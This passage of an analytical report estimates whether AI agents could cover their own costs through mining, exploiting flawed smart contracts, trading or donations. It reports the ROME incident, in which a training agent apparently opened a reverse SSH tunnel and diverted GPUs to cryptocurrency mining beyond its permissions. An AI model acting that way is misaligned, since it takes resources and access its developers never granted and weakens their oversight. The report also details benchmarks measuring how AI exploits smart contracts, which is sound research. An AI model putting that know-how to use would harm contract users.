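|---|---|---|
| Income needed per day | $24 | $500 |
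| Share of the Monero network | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Hashes per second | 727,000 | 15.1 million |
| Fast desktop processors | about 36 | about 760 |
| Average wait for a block without a pool | 14 days | 16 hours |

The waiting time matters because of the bankruptcy risk described earlier. Without a pool, the small agent would receive about 329 dollars every two weeks on average, and an unlucky month could use up its reserves. A pool makes income steadier, but it may hold back small payments. Two of the pools on MiningBoard's list pay out only once a miner has earned 0.25 coins, or 137 dollars. The small agent would reach that in six days, while someone with a single desktop would need about seven months.

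Income per machine also depends on the coin's price and the network's total computing power. On 18 May 2026, CoinWarz's *Monero Hashrate Chart* showed a price of 388 dollars and a network hashrate of 6.52 GH/s, at which the same desktop would earn 51 cents a day. By October the price had risen by 41%, but income per machine had risen by only 28% because the network had grown too.

Renting a server costs more than this mining earns. Suppose a cloud server that mines as fast as the desktop costs 1.20 dollars an hour, or 28.80 dollars a day. Mining on it would lose more than 28 dollars a day, and would still lose money at a tenth of the rent. Someone who already owns the desktop would keep about 30 cents a day if it draws 150 watts and power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

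The large example agent could mine on the CPUs that come with its rented GPUs, since it has already paid for them. If those CPUs performed as well as four fast desktops, they would earn $2.64 a day, about half a percent of the agent's costs. Mining on the GPUs would use capacity that the agent's own model needs.

The total mining reward is fixed, which also limits how many agents could support themselves by mining. If AI agents replaced all other Monero miners and got their hardware for free, October's reward would support about 470 large agents.

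### Mining at someone else's expense

Mining becomes attractive when someone else pays for the machines. For years, criminals have run mining software on computers they have broken into, a practice called cryptojacking. Some insiders mine on equipment at work. QOSHE's *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), a column from The Age, mentions investigations at a Texas school district, an e-sports league and Australia's Bureau of Meteorology.

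At the assumed cloud prices, the victim pays about 44 dollars for each dollar of Monero the cryptojacker mines. The security company Sysdig found a similar ratio in a real case. Its *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* traced about 8,100 dollars of mined coins to a group called TeamTNT and estimated the cost to the victims at 430,000 dollars, or 53 dollars for each dollar mined.

The thief does not pay for this inefficiency, but it limits how long the theft can go unnoticed. Victims' cloud bills would have to rise by about 1,050 dollars a day to cover the small example agent's costs, and by about 22,000 dollars a day to cover the large one's. A big company might overlook the smaller increase for a few weeks, but few would overlook the larger one past the next invoice.

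On a home computer, the victim pays only for extra electricity. A desktop that earns the miner 66 cents a day might add 50 or 60 cents to the household's bill, which few people would notice. But the miner would need dozens or hundreds of victims to earn enough for the example agents.

AI agents have given criminals a new way to find such victims. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports that China's cybersecurity response centre, CNCERT, warned about this in June 2026. Users install "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do, and malicious ones can trick users into running mining software. The proceeds go to the people who wrote the add-on, so this is evidence of humans profiting from agents, not of agents earning for themselves.

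### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team led by Weixun Wang, describes the best-known case of an agent mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The team was building ROME, a model for programming tasks. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic scorer rates the model's attempts at tasks and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt ran in a sandbox with restricted network access.

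Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about the team's training servers. The alerts covered attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The researchers concluded from the logs that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

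They report that the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that can let an outside computer in. They also report the "unauthorized repurposing of provisioned GPU capacity for cryptocurrency mining", which took computing power away from training and raised costs. Neither act was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

The match in timing is good evidence that the agent's code caused the traffic, but weaker evidence that the mining originated with the model. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and a mining program hidden in one of them would have started when the agent ran the code. This is less likely because the team chose popular, well-maintained repositories, but the paper doesn't discuss the possibility.

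The researchers leave out the details that matter most for judging whether agents can cover their own costs: the coin, the wallet, the amount and how long the mining lasted. If the agent didn't control the wallet, it earned nothing for itself. Even if it did, the income from GPU mining would have been tiny compared with the cost of the chips.

The paper also does not demonstrate a motive. The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use during reinforcement learning. In AI safety, "instrumental" usually suggests that a model wants something as a means to another goal, which here would be money or computing power, but "side effects" suggests an accident. The researchers quote no reasoning by ROME that would show which it was.

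### What the press and the sceptics added

The incident attracted little attention until March 2026, when the head of an AI company posted the passage on X. News reports then added interpretations that did not come from the researchers' evidence. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) said ROME had "apparently decided" that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* described a "side hustle", and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to the theory of instrumental goals.

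heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* went further on another point, reporting that the researchers had ruled out prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the agent reads) and any other manipulation. They had in fact said only that the task prompts didn't ask for mining. The incident database of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, is no better as confirmation. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* has an AI-generated explanation that justifies the classification mainly with other events, including a lawsuit over a chatbot.

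SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned* asked whether ROME had decided to mine at all. The most detailed doubts were in the comments on the LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*. One commenter noticed that the researchers describe the incident in a section about preparing training data, although they say it happened during reinforcement learning. A different model, which was producing examples for ROME to learn from, might therefore have done the mining.

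Another commenter quoted a post on X, presenting it as a follow-up from Alibaba. According to the post, a model assigned to investigate unusually high CPU use on a server decided to "simulate a cryptocurrency miner" so that there would be something suspicious to find. The post also says that monitoring caught this immediately and that it all happened in an isolated sandbox.

This explanation would be much more ordinary, since the model would have been staging evidence for its task rather than seeking money. But nobody in the discussion established that the account spoke for Alibaba, and the post conflicts with the paper on several points. The researchers described real GPU capacity, activity outside the sandbox and alerts they first misread. A simulated miner also wouldn't explain the tunnel. The post may describe only one of several episodes.

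The authors don't seem to have cleared this up. Wang and Alibaba did not respond to The Block in March, and Alibaba did not respond in September when Reuters asked about its wider review of Chinese agents. According to *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters story, reporters examined more than 200 documents and found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. *跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, adds that security systems detected and blocked ROME's activity.

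ROME is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent in training can start mining on its developer's machines without being asked, but it is not an example of an agent earning enough to cover its own costs. The team responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the model's training data.

### Where someone can stop a miner

The owner of the computers is best placed to stop an agent from mining. Mining enough to support an agent means keeping many processors busy all day, and cloud providers recognize that pattern. Alibaba Cloud tells customers to watch for CPU use that stays above 80% or keeps returning to that level. Its security service sends alerts when it detects mining software or communication with a mining pool.

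Other monitoring companies include similar checks as standard. Datadog's *Crypto miner process observed* documents a rule that flagged individual mining programs. In May 2026 Datadog replaced that rule with one that combines several signs of mining, which should produce fewer false alarms.

High load is a much less useful warning of mining on a machine that trains AI models, where the chips are supposed to be busy, than on a web server that is normally half idle. In ROME's case, network traffic revealed the mining, but the researchers still needed several rounds of alerts before they connected the traffic with the agent.

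An alert also doesn't stop mining unless someone acts on it. An older ITPro report, *Alibaba ECS instances targeted in new cryptojacking campaign*, describes a system that notified customers about malicious software but left them to deal with it. Some attackers wrote their malware to remove the monitoring software.

This arrangement works if the customer is a victim, who has a reason to stop the mining. It works badly if the customer is the agent itself or an operator who shares its income, because the provider would be warning someone who profits from the mining. The provider can still close the account, but the price of renting is the more reliable protection here, because a miner that pays its own bill will run out of money even if the account stays open.

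Other gatekeepers have less power over a miner:

- Enter: Mining software is free and a wallet needs no approval, so the only barrier is access to computers. An agent must rent them, which brings in a hosting company, or use machines that belong to somebody else.
- Earn: The network pays by fixed rules. A pool's operator can refuse to pay a particular miner, but the largest Monero pool has only 30.7% of the network and a rejected miner can go to another. *Monero Hashrate* estimates that another 10 to 15% mines through P2Pool, which has no central operator.
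- Hold: Like bitcoin, Monero has no issuer that could freeze a balance. It also gives investigators much less to follow than Bitcoin's public ledger does.
- Spend: Many exchanges refuse to handle privacy coins such as Monero, so the coin that suits ordinary computers best is also one of the harder ones to turn into dollars.

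## Taking funds from flawed smart contracts

Hackers took about 972 million dollars from cryptocurrency projects in 207 incidents in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the security company Immunefi cited in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). That is about 5.4 million dollars a day, more than twenty times Monero's total mining rewards of about 237,000 dollars a day. Some of the stolen money came from smart contracts with mistakes in their code, and AI models have become good at finding such mistakes. Tests of how much an agent could take this way have produced results from zero to tens of millions of dollars, but most of them are a poor guide to what it could earn in an ordinary week.

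### Why a flaw is worth money at once

A smart contract pays whoever meets its conditions. Developers try to write conditions that let each user withdraw only their own money. If they make a mistake, a request they never meant to allow may still meet the conditions. The network carries out this request like any other, and the coins go to the requester's address.

Most other hacking pays less directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who misused its models, describes a Russian-speaking hacker who copied about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, then tried to get between 1.5 and 2.5 million dollars for it by extortion or by selling it on criminal forums. Either way, somebody else had to agree to pay. A person who robs a smart contract gets the money directly, without a buyer or an accomplice.

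In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, Schneier calls smart contracts a dumb idea because a human process "is actually a security feature". A bank clerk can hold back a strange withdrawal and phone the customer, while a smart contract has only the checks its developers thought of.

*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains how two customs of the field make things worse. Projects usually publish their source code so that users can check it, but an attacker's model can read it too. Developers also often stay anonymous and give no address for reports, so a well-meaning person who finds a flaw may have nobody to tell.

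### SCONE-bench

Researchers can measure this ability without anyone losing real money. They copy the state of a blockchain at some past date onto their own computer, let a model try to take funds from a contract there, and measure the result in dollars.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, built in a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. It contains 405 contracts on three blockchains that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the agent gets the source code, the contract's balances, programming tools and one hour. The agent succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 more of the chain's own coin than it started with. Each model had eight attempts at each contract, and the best one counted.

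Ten models together took $550.1 million in simulated funds from 207 of the 405 contracts. The models might have read about many of these attacks during training, so the researchers also looked at 34 attacks that happened after most of the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, models had reproduced 2% of these later attacks, for about $5,000.

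Two of the 19 contracts account for 92% of the 4.6 million dollars. The other 17 averaged about 22,000 dollars each. Xiao and colleagues found that the size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held and hardly at all on the complexity of the attack. Skill still mattered after a model found a flaw. On one contract, GPT-5 took 1.12 million dollars and Opus 4.5 took 3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 looked for other places where the same flaw applied.

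The researchers conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own, but this claim is too broad because they left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. They also started each agent with a million coins, which in ether would be worth well over a billion dollars. This probably matters less than it seems, because real attackers can often borrow what they need.

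### Scanning ordinary contracts

To include the cost of finding a flawed contract, Xiao and colleagues ran a second experiment on contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance's chain between April and October 2025 and kept the 2,849 tokens that had public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 in liquidity.

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each got one attempt per contract, again on a copy of the chain. Both found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars in total. GPT-5 cost 3,476 dollars to run, or 1.22 dollars per contract, so its net gain was 218 dollars. That would pay the large example agent's bill of 500 dollars a day for ten and a half hours, or the small example agent's bill for nine days.

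Even this comparison is too favorable to the agent, because the agent can't collect the same money twice. The 2,849 contracts were what remained of six months of deployments on that chain. Spread over those six months, the two flaws were worth about 20 dollars a day, or 1.19 dollars after the cost of the model.

An agent that scanned continuously might have done better. The more valuable flaw yielded about 2,500 dollars in October, but would have yielded nearly 19,000 in June, when the token's market held more money. Catching it then would have raised the average to about 110 dollars a day before costs, enough for the small agent but not for the large one. Covering more chains and other kinds of contract would bring in more money but also cost more.

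The income would also be very irregular. The scan found one usable flaw per 1,425 contracts, so an agent would spend an average of 1,738 dollars to find each one. An agent that started with 1,000 dollars could scan about 820 contracts and would have a 56% chance of running out of money before finding one.

However, costs are falling. The number of tokens that Claude models needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations. A 70% saving would have cut the cost of the scan to about $1,040 and left a profit of about $2,650, enough to cover the large agent's bills for five days. Better filtering could save more, since nearly all of the money was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

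### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the benchmark in May 2026 with newer models. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, when the training data of every tested model had already ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulated funds. The next-best model took $20 million.

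Among Anthropic's models released since Opus 4.5, the amount taken from flawed contracts doubled for every 0.7 months between release dates. For earlier models, the doubling time was 1.1 months according to Cheng and colleagues and 1.3 months according to the December publication.

This trend can't last long. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) suggests there is roughly $130 billion to take. If simulated takings kept doubling every 0.7 months, they would grow from $35 million to more than that in a little over eight months. Tests on the 12 contracts also can't show much more growth, because Mythos Preview has already exploited them all and a better model could only take more from each.

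The rise from $4.6 million to $35 million also can't be attributed to better models alone, because the two tests used different contracts. Even the second-best model took more than four times the earlier total on the new set. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the scan of ordinary contracts with Mythos Preview. Doing so would have shown much more about whether an agent could cover its costs with this income.

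They expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, a window that opened in late November 2026.

### Rival benchmarks

OpenAI built a similar test with the investment firm Paradigm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the test uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of which were public competitions to find mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at taking the money, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, reported that at least four of the "high severity" flaws in the set could not be exploited in practice.

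Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, suspected that models had seen many of the audits in training. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, by which time all the models they tested had been released. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. Five agents then tried to take funds from all 22 contracts, with six hours for each, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failed transactions.

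*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results, based on 541 past thefts on nine blockchains. It tests three skills separately: finding the flaw, taking the money and repairing the contract. For the second task, the agent was given the type of flaw and the function that contained it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 57.4 million dollars over 200 cases, at a cost of 2.39 dollars per case. On average, it took 43.7% of what the real thief had made, with each case capped at 100%.

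Specialised software can raise the success rate further. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes an academic system that succeeded in over 78% of past cases with every model its developers tried, taking between $86 million and $110 million in simulation.

### Why the results differ so much

| Test | What the agent had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, later cases | Contract known to have a usable flaw | 19 of 34, $4.6 million |
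| Cheng and colleagues | Contract known to have a usable flaw | 12 of 12, $35 million |
| Huang, Jiang and colleagues | Type of flaw and where it was | $57.4 million over 200 cases |
| Peng and colleagues | Contract known to have a usable flaw | 0 of 110 attempts |
| Xiao and colleagues, scan | 2,849 ordinary contracts | 2 flaws, $3,694 |

For each dollar of model costs, GPT-5.5 took about $120,000 in CyberChainBench, while GPT-5 took $1.06 in the scan. GPT-5.5 is a better model, but most of the difference comes from the choice of contracts. Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that the agents could use, compared with only about one in 1,425 in the scan.

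The contracts in benchmarks also hold more money. The median theft in CyberChainBench was 49,000 dollars, while the mean was 2.1 million because of a few enormous thefts, including one of 513 million. The median is the better guide to what an agent would get from a typical success, and it would pay the large example agent's bills for 98 days. But contracts that hold a lot of money tend to be harder targets. OpenAI says that widely used contracts get much more scrutiny than the ones in its own benchmark.

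The zero in Peng, Wu and Zhou's test is harder to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect score. They tested older models, and their agents had to obtain the tokens needed for an attack, whereas SCONE-bench gives agents a large supply of coins and counts the best of eight attempts. Their result is good evidence that agents in early 2026 depended heavily on favourable conditions, but weak evidence about agents in December 2026.

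### Competition and audits

Other people quickly found both flaws from the 2025 scan. The researchers couldn't reach either developer. While they were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the more valuable flaw, an anonymous white-hat (a hacker who acts to protect the owners) recovered and returned it. A real attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent discovered it.

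A single equally good rival would make the 2025 scan unprofitable, because only one attacker can take the money but every attacker pays for the search. If two such agents scan the same 2,849 contracts and each has an even chance of reaching a flaw first, each can expect 1,847 dollars in income and 3,476 dollars in costs, an average loss of 1,629 dollars. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 come from different companies and still found the same two flaws, which suggests that rival agents would often be after the same money.

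Developers can run the same models before they deploy a contract, and it costs them much less than it costs an attacker. A developer knows which contract to check and pays about $1.22 for one pass over it, while an attacker has to pay that for every contract it searches. If developers did this routinely, the flaws that today's models find easily would mostly disappear, and an attacker would need a better model than the developer used.

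AI audits still miss many flaws, though. The best agent in Peng and colleagues' retest found 47.5% of the flaws in the EVMbench audits. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports the security company Nethermind's own figures for its AI tool, which flagged 30% of the problems that human auditors found across 29 audits, and 42% of the critical ones. Bankless adds that the incentives favour attack, because successful attackers gain money while successful defenders only prevent a loss.

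Once a contract is in use, repairing it is much harder than taking its funds. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 produced a working repair in only 23.4% of cases, even when given a record of the actual attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped 98.9% of attacks, but only 1.1% of the repairs passed because nearly all of them also broke the contract for honest users. Of the 541 robbed contracts, 388 had no mechanism for replacing their code, so even a perfect repair could not have been applied to them.

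Huang, Ji and colleagues propose making contract code harder for models to analyse. Their system, DeLLMGuard, spreads a contract over several addresses, so an agent must work out how the parts fit together before it can look for flaws. In a test on 387 vulnerable contracts, it reduced the share of flaws that agents diagnosed correctly from 23.5% to 6.6%. But the flaws remain, and unpaid white-hats have to do the same extra work as thieves. The method mainly raises the cost of scanning thousands of contracts, which determines whether an agent can profit.

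Nobody can count the thefts that audits have prevented. The Block reports that the first half of 2026 had more incidents than any earlier half-year, but that losses from exploits in decentralised finance (lending and trading services built on smart contracts) were 74% below their 2022 peak. Better auditing might explain part of the fall, but so might lower balances or coin prices.

### Limited markets and emergency pauses

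A thief often ends up with an obscure token and has to sell it for something more useful. The market for that token may hold only a few thousand dollars, and each sale pushes down the price of the next. The scan accounted for this by counting what the agents had left after selling on the simulated markets. It did not account for the later step of turning the proceeds into ordinary money.

Some contracts have a pause function, which lets their developers stop withdrawals in an emergency. It works well if someone notices an attack in progress, but nearly all the thefts in CyberChainBench took place within a single transaction, so the money was gone before anyone could react. A pause can still protect other contracts with the same flaw, and those contracts may hold most of the money at risk.

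The power to pause a contract also creates risks. An unnecessary pause locks up honest users' money, and in some contracts the key that controls the pause also controls other things a thief would want. The Block reports findings by the security company Blockaid that attackers on the Solana blockchain already target the systems that sign transactions instead of the contract code. A contract without special keys gives these attackers less to steal, but nobody can stop it if something goes wrong.

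### AI in real thefts

Some evidence suggests that thieves already use AI against smart contracts, but all of it involves people using AI as a tool. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer. Huang, Ji and colleagues cite the security company Halborn, which reported signs that the attacker had used an AI assistant.

The best-documented cases of 2026 are two thefts in April that netted almost 600 million dollars in total. One of the platforms robbed failed, and investors fled the other. Bloomberg reports that the analysis firm TRM Labs thinks the attackers, probably groups linked to North Korea, used AI to choose targets and design the exploits. TRM Labs inferred the use of AI largely from how sophisticated the thefts were, which is weaker evidence than records from the model would be.

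If Immunefi's total includes both April thefts, they make up about 60% of the losses in the first half of the year. The remaining 205 incidents averaged about $1.8 million each.

An even larger theft seems to have had little to do with contract flaws. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI blames North Korean hackers for taking more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance. Security experts believe these hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Agents may well be able to do that too, but SCONE-bench and competing benchmarks don't test it.

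Anthropic's report on the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 describes cyber cases involving stolen passwords and data, not smart contracts. AI did much of the technical work, sometimes for hours or days without supervision, but humans were still heavily involved in choosing targets and turning the results into money. That last step is much easier when the target is a smart contract, so a human's absence would matter less there than in most cybercrime. However, Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, so its records would not include a thief who used an open-weight model.

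The report also argues that automation makes small targets worth attacking, because it lowers the cost of each attempt while the possible gain stays the same. The number of incidents was a record, while losses were much lower than in 2022. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that AI caused the change.

### Kill switches in agents' own contracts

A pause function protects a contract's users from thieves. Another proposal would protect the public from contracts that AI agents deploy by requiring each one to include a kill switch, a function that lets a chosen person shut the contract down permanently. Switching off the agent in Marino and Juels's story would not stop the pyramid scheme, but someone could end it with a kill switch.

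But users would have to trust whoever holds the switch, when a smart contract's appeal is that strangers needn't trust each other. If someone can shut the contract down, a worker who has finished a job might never get paid, and a depositor's money might be stuck. A thief could also steal the holder's key, or the holder could give in to threats.

A milder switch could block new deposits but leave withdrawals open, or it could require several people to agree before it works. The first would help against the pyramid scheme by stopping new victims from paying in, but the agent could still withdraw what it had already collected. Requiring several people to agree protects users from one dishonest person who controls the switch, but it slows the response to an emergency.

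Enforcement is a bigger problem. A blockchain accepts a contract whether or not it has a kill switch, so an agent that controls its own keys can leave the switch out. The company that supplies an agent's wallet or programming tools could refuse to deploy contracts without one. That would help with supervised agents that make mistakes, which may be the more common case, but it would not restrain an agent that had escaped supervision. It also would not prevent theft, because a thief takes funds from someone else's contract.

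### Where a thief could run into a gatekeeper

The company that serves the model is the gatekeeper at the entry step. Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran their main tests with safety filters switched off, using programmes for trusted researchers. An anonymous agent could not easily join those programmes. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, took 44.7 million dollars in the same test at 37 cents per case, and the large example agent could run a similar model on its own rented GPUs.

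The small example agent would struggle, because MiniMax M2.7, a newer version of the cheap model it uses, correctly identified the flaw in only 4.6% of cases and scored 12.0% at taking the money when told where to look. Either agent would also need some of the chain's own coin to pay fees.

Nobody has to approve the payment when an agent takes funds from a flawed contract. A developer with a pause function can block the transaction, and a faster rival can take the funds first, but either has to act before the agent's transaction goes through.

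Holding stolen money is riskier than holding mined coins. The theft appears on a public ledger and has victims who want their money back, so investigators may start following the agent's address within hours. A stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens at that address, but nobody can freeze ether. Exchanges and other businesses may also refuse coins that investigators have traced to a theft. These controls work best against large, well-known thefts. If an obscure contract loses 1,000 dollars and nobody can find its developer, there may be no one to report the theft. The 2025 scan found that an agent could carry out thefts of this kind.

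## Trading, issuing tokens and receiving gifts

An agent can also make money on a blockchain without stealing or working for anyone. It can trade coins, bet on events, issue its own token or accept donations from people who like it. Some agents have become rich on paper this way, but in the best-documented cases people supplied the starting money and often held the keys to the agent's wallet too.

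### Who pays for a trader's profit

A trader who buys ether before its price rises makes the same percentage gain as everyone else who held ether over that period. Investors attribute this gain to exposure, which takes no skill, and call any return beyond it alpha. All traders' holdings together earn what the market earns, so one trader can beat the market only if others trail it. After fees, the average trader does worse than someone who bought once and held.

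Arbitrage means profiting from a price difference between two places. If a token costs $1.00 on one exchange and $1.02 on another, a trader can buy on the first, sell on the second and keep two cents per token. The profit comes from people who offered to trade at an out-of-date price. The first trade closes the gap, so later traders can't profit from it.

On a blockchain, traders can also pay to go first, because the businesses that assemble blocks choose the order of transactions. If several programs detect a price gap worth 100 dollars, they bid against each other until most of the 100 dollars goes to the block's assembler. The program with the lowest costs wins. A rich trader can keep coins ready on many exchanges and trade in larger amounts, which makes fixed costs matter less. A language model that needs several seconds to answer is too slow to compete in these trades. It could write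 a faster trading program, but that program would compete with ones that firms have been improving for years.

Agents can easily lose money by trading. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) point out in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* that an agent with a publicly known wallet is vulnerable to front-running, in which another trader anticipates its order, buys first and sells to it at a higher price. Many of the agents they studied also held tokens that each had a total market value below $10 million, and in markets that small an agent's own trades move the price against it.

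Prediction markets sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 60 cents and the agent correctly puts the probability at 65%, it can expect to gain five cents at the seller's expense. To cover its costs of 24 dollars a day, the small example agent would have to buy 480 such contracts a day for 288 dollars. If they took 30 days to settle, it would have 8,640 dollars tied up at any time. The large example agent, at 500 dollars a day, would need 180,000 dollars. Both would have to keep finding mispriced contracts with enough sellers.

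### Capital as a barrier

Trading income depends on how much money the agent already has. The table shows how much capital each example agent would need to cover its costs at a steady return.

| Return per year | Small example agent | Large example agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $175,200 | $3.65 million |
| 10% | $87,600 | $1.83 million |
| 50% | $17,520 | $365,000 |

An agent with 1,000 dollars would need to earn a return of 876% a year to pay even the small agent's bills. Borrowing can increase both the stake and the losses. A trader with five dollars of exposure for each dollar of its own loses everything if the price falls by 20%. Lenders on a blockchain usually want collateral worth more than the loan, since they can't pursue an anonymous borrower.

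### Trials in live markets

The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, in which the American lab Nof1 gives each model real money to trade without human intervention and publishes the results. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the trial's purpose is to observe how models behave under real financial constraints, not to sell a trading tool.

In the first season, six models each traded cryptocurrency with 10,000 dollars for about two weeks in autumn 2025. Malik (2025), in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*, reports gains of 22.32% for Qwen3-Max and 4.89% for DeepSeek. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the other final balances as 5,799 dollars for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4,208 for Grok and 4,126 for GPT-5. The six models' combined balance fell from 60,000 dollars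 to about 42,300, a loss of 29.5%. Bitcoin ended the season at roughly its starting price, so holding it would have beaten four of the six.

Qwen's profit was about 159 dollars a day, which would pay for six small agents but cover less than a third of the cost of a large one. With a stake of 1,000 dollars, the same percentage gain would have earned 16 dollars a day, too little for even one small agent.

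The University of Hong Kong (HKU) ran a similar test in the foreign exchange market, described in HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* Agents from ten model families traded live for six weeks. According to HKU, Qwen did best, gaining 9.9%, while DeepSeek, which came second in Alpha Arena, lost 15.1%. Models that traded more often or took more risk did not reliably earn more.

Qwen's two wins may not show skill, because even if both results were pure luck, the first winner would have had a one in ten chance of winning the second test. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that also counts against skill. Agents in 3,505 vaults, all running the same Qwen model, traded real ether for 12 joke tokens over 21 days. The median vault ended with 49.2% of its starting value, and only 16.2% of vaults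 made a profit.

Conditions in that trial were harsh, since each trade cost 2.3% in fees and the rules periodically eliminated the weakest token. Fees on roughly $20 million of trading came to about $460,000, which went to the platform and to those who supplied the tokens' markets. The agents also tended to act alike. On one day, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour, and late buyers in such a rush pay a price that earlier buyers have pushed up.

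The same team's next group of agents traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. By late July they had lost 217,000 dollars, and they would have lost 148,000 even without fees. In one week in August, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well human traders do. But the simulation also overstated the agents' results, because their orders never moved the price.

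### How little a few weeks prove

Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 20% a year, with a standard deviation of 60% a year in its results relative to the market, which is plausible for a risky cryptocurrency trader. Over two weeks, skill adds about 0.8% to its return, while luck typically moves the result by about 12% in either direction. Statisticians usually call an effect significant only if it is at least twice its standard error. Reaching that threshold would take (2 × 60 / 20)² = 36 years of trading.

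Experiments confirm how much luck matters. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models in 91 runs on three historical periods of the US stock market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. Barton and colleagues found that shifting an otherwise identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn a $21 gain into an $88 loss.

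None of Wang's 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. That alone doesn't rule out skill, because a year is a short sample and the models were only small to mid-size. But Wang also compared each decision with buying or selling a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance would give the 50th. A simple rule that followed price trends made more money than any of the agents.

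A better model may not improve an agent's trading much. Barton and colleagues gave three leading models the same 416 trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Claude Fable 5 cost about 49 cents per situation and a cheap Qwen model about 2 cents. An agent with 24 dollars a day could afford 49 decisions with Claude Fable 5 or about 1,200 with the Qwen model, if it spent the money on nothing else.

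*When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that agents can trade profitably in real time and often beat buying and holding. But one of its agent designs lost 38.72% on Tesla shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so any single result is hard to trust. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models in live markets, but for only 50 trading days.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated account that rose 34.5% in less than six months, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 rose 14.4%. The account also fell further from its peak than the fund did. It ran on fixed fallback rules, and the researchers tested versions with language models only by replaying past markets, so the gain is better evidence for the rules than for the models.

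### Truth Terminal

The most famous AI fortune is that of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, and very little of it came from trading. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher (Walker, 2025, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*), created the chatbot. It came out of Infinite Backrooms, a project in which two AI instances talk to each other endlessly.

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin, which he described as a grant without conditions, according to Telegrafi's *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies*. The gift would cover the small example agent's costs for more than five years, or the large one's for 100 days.

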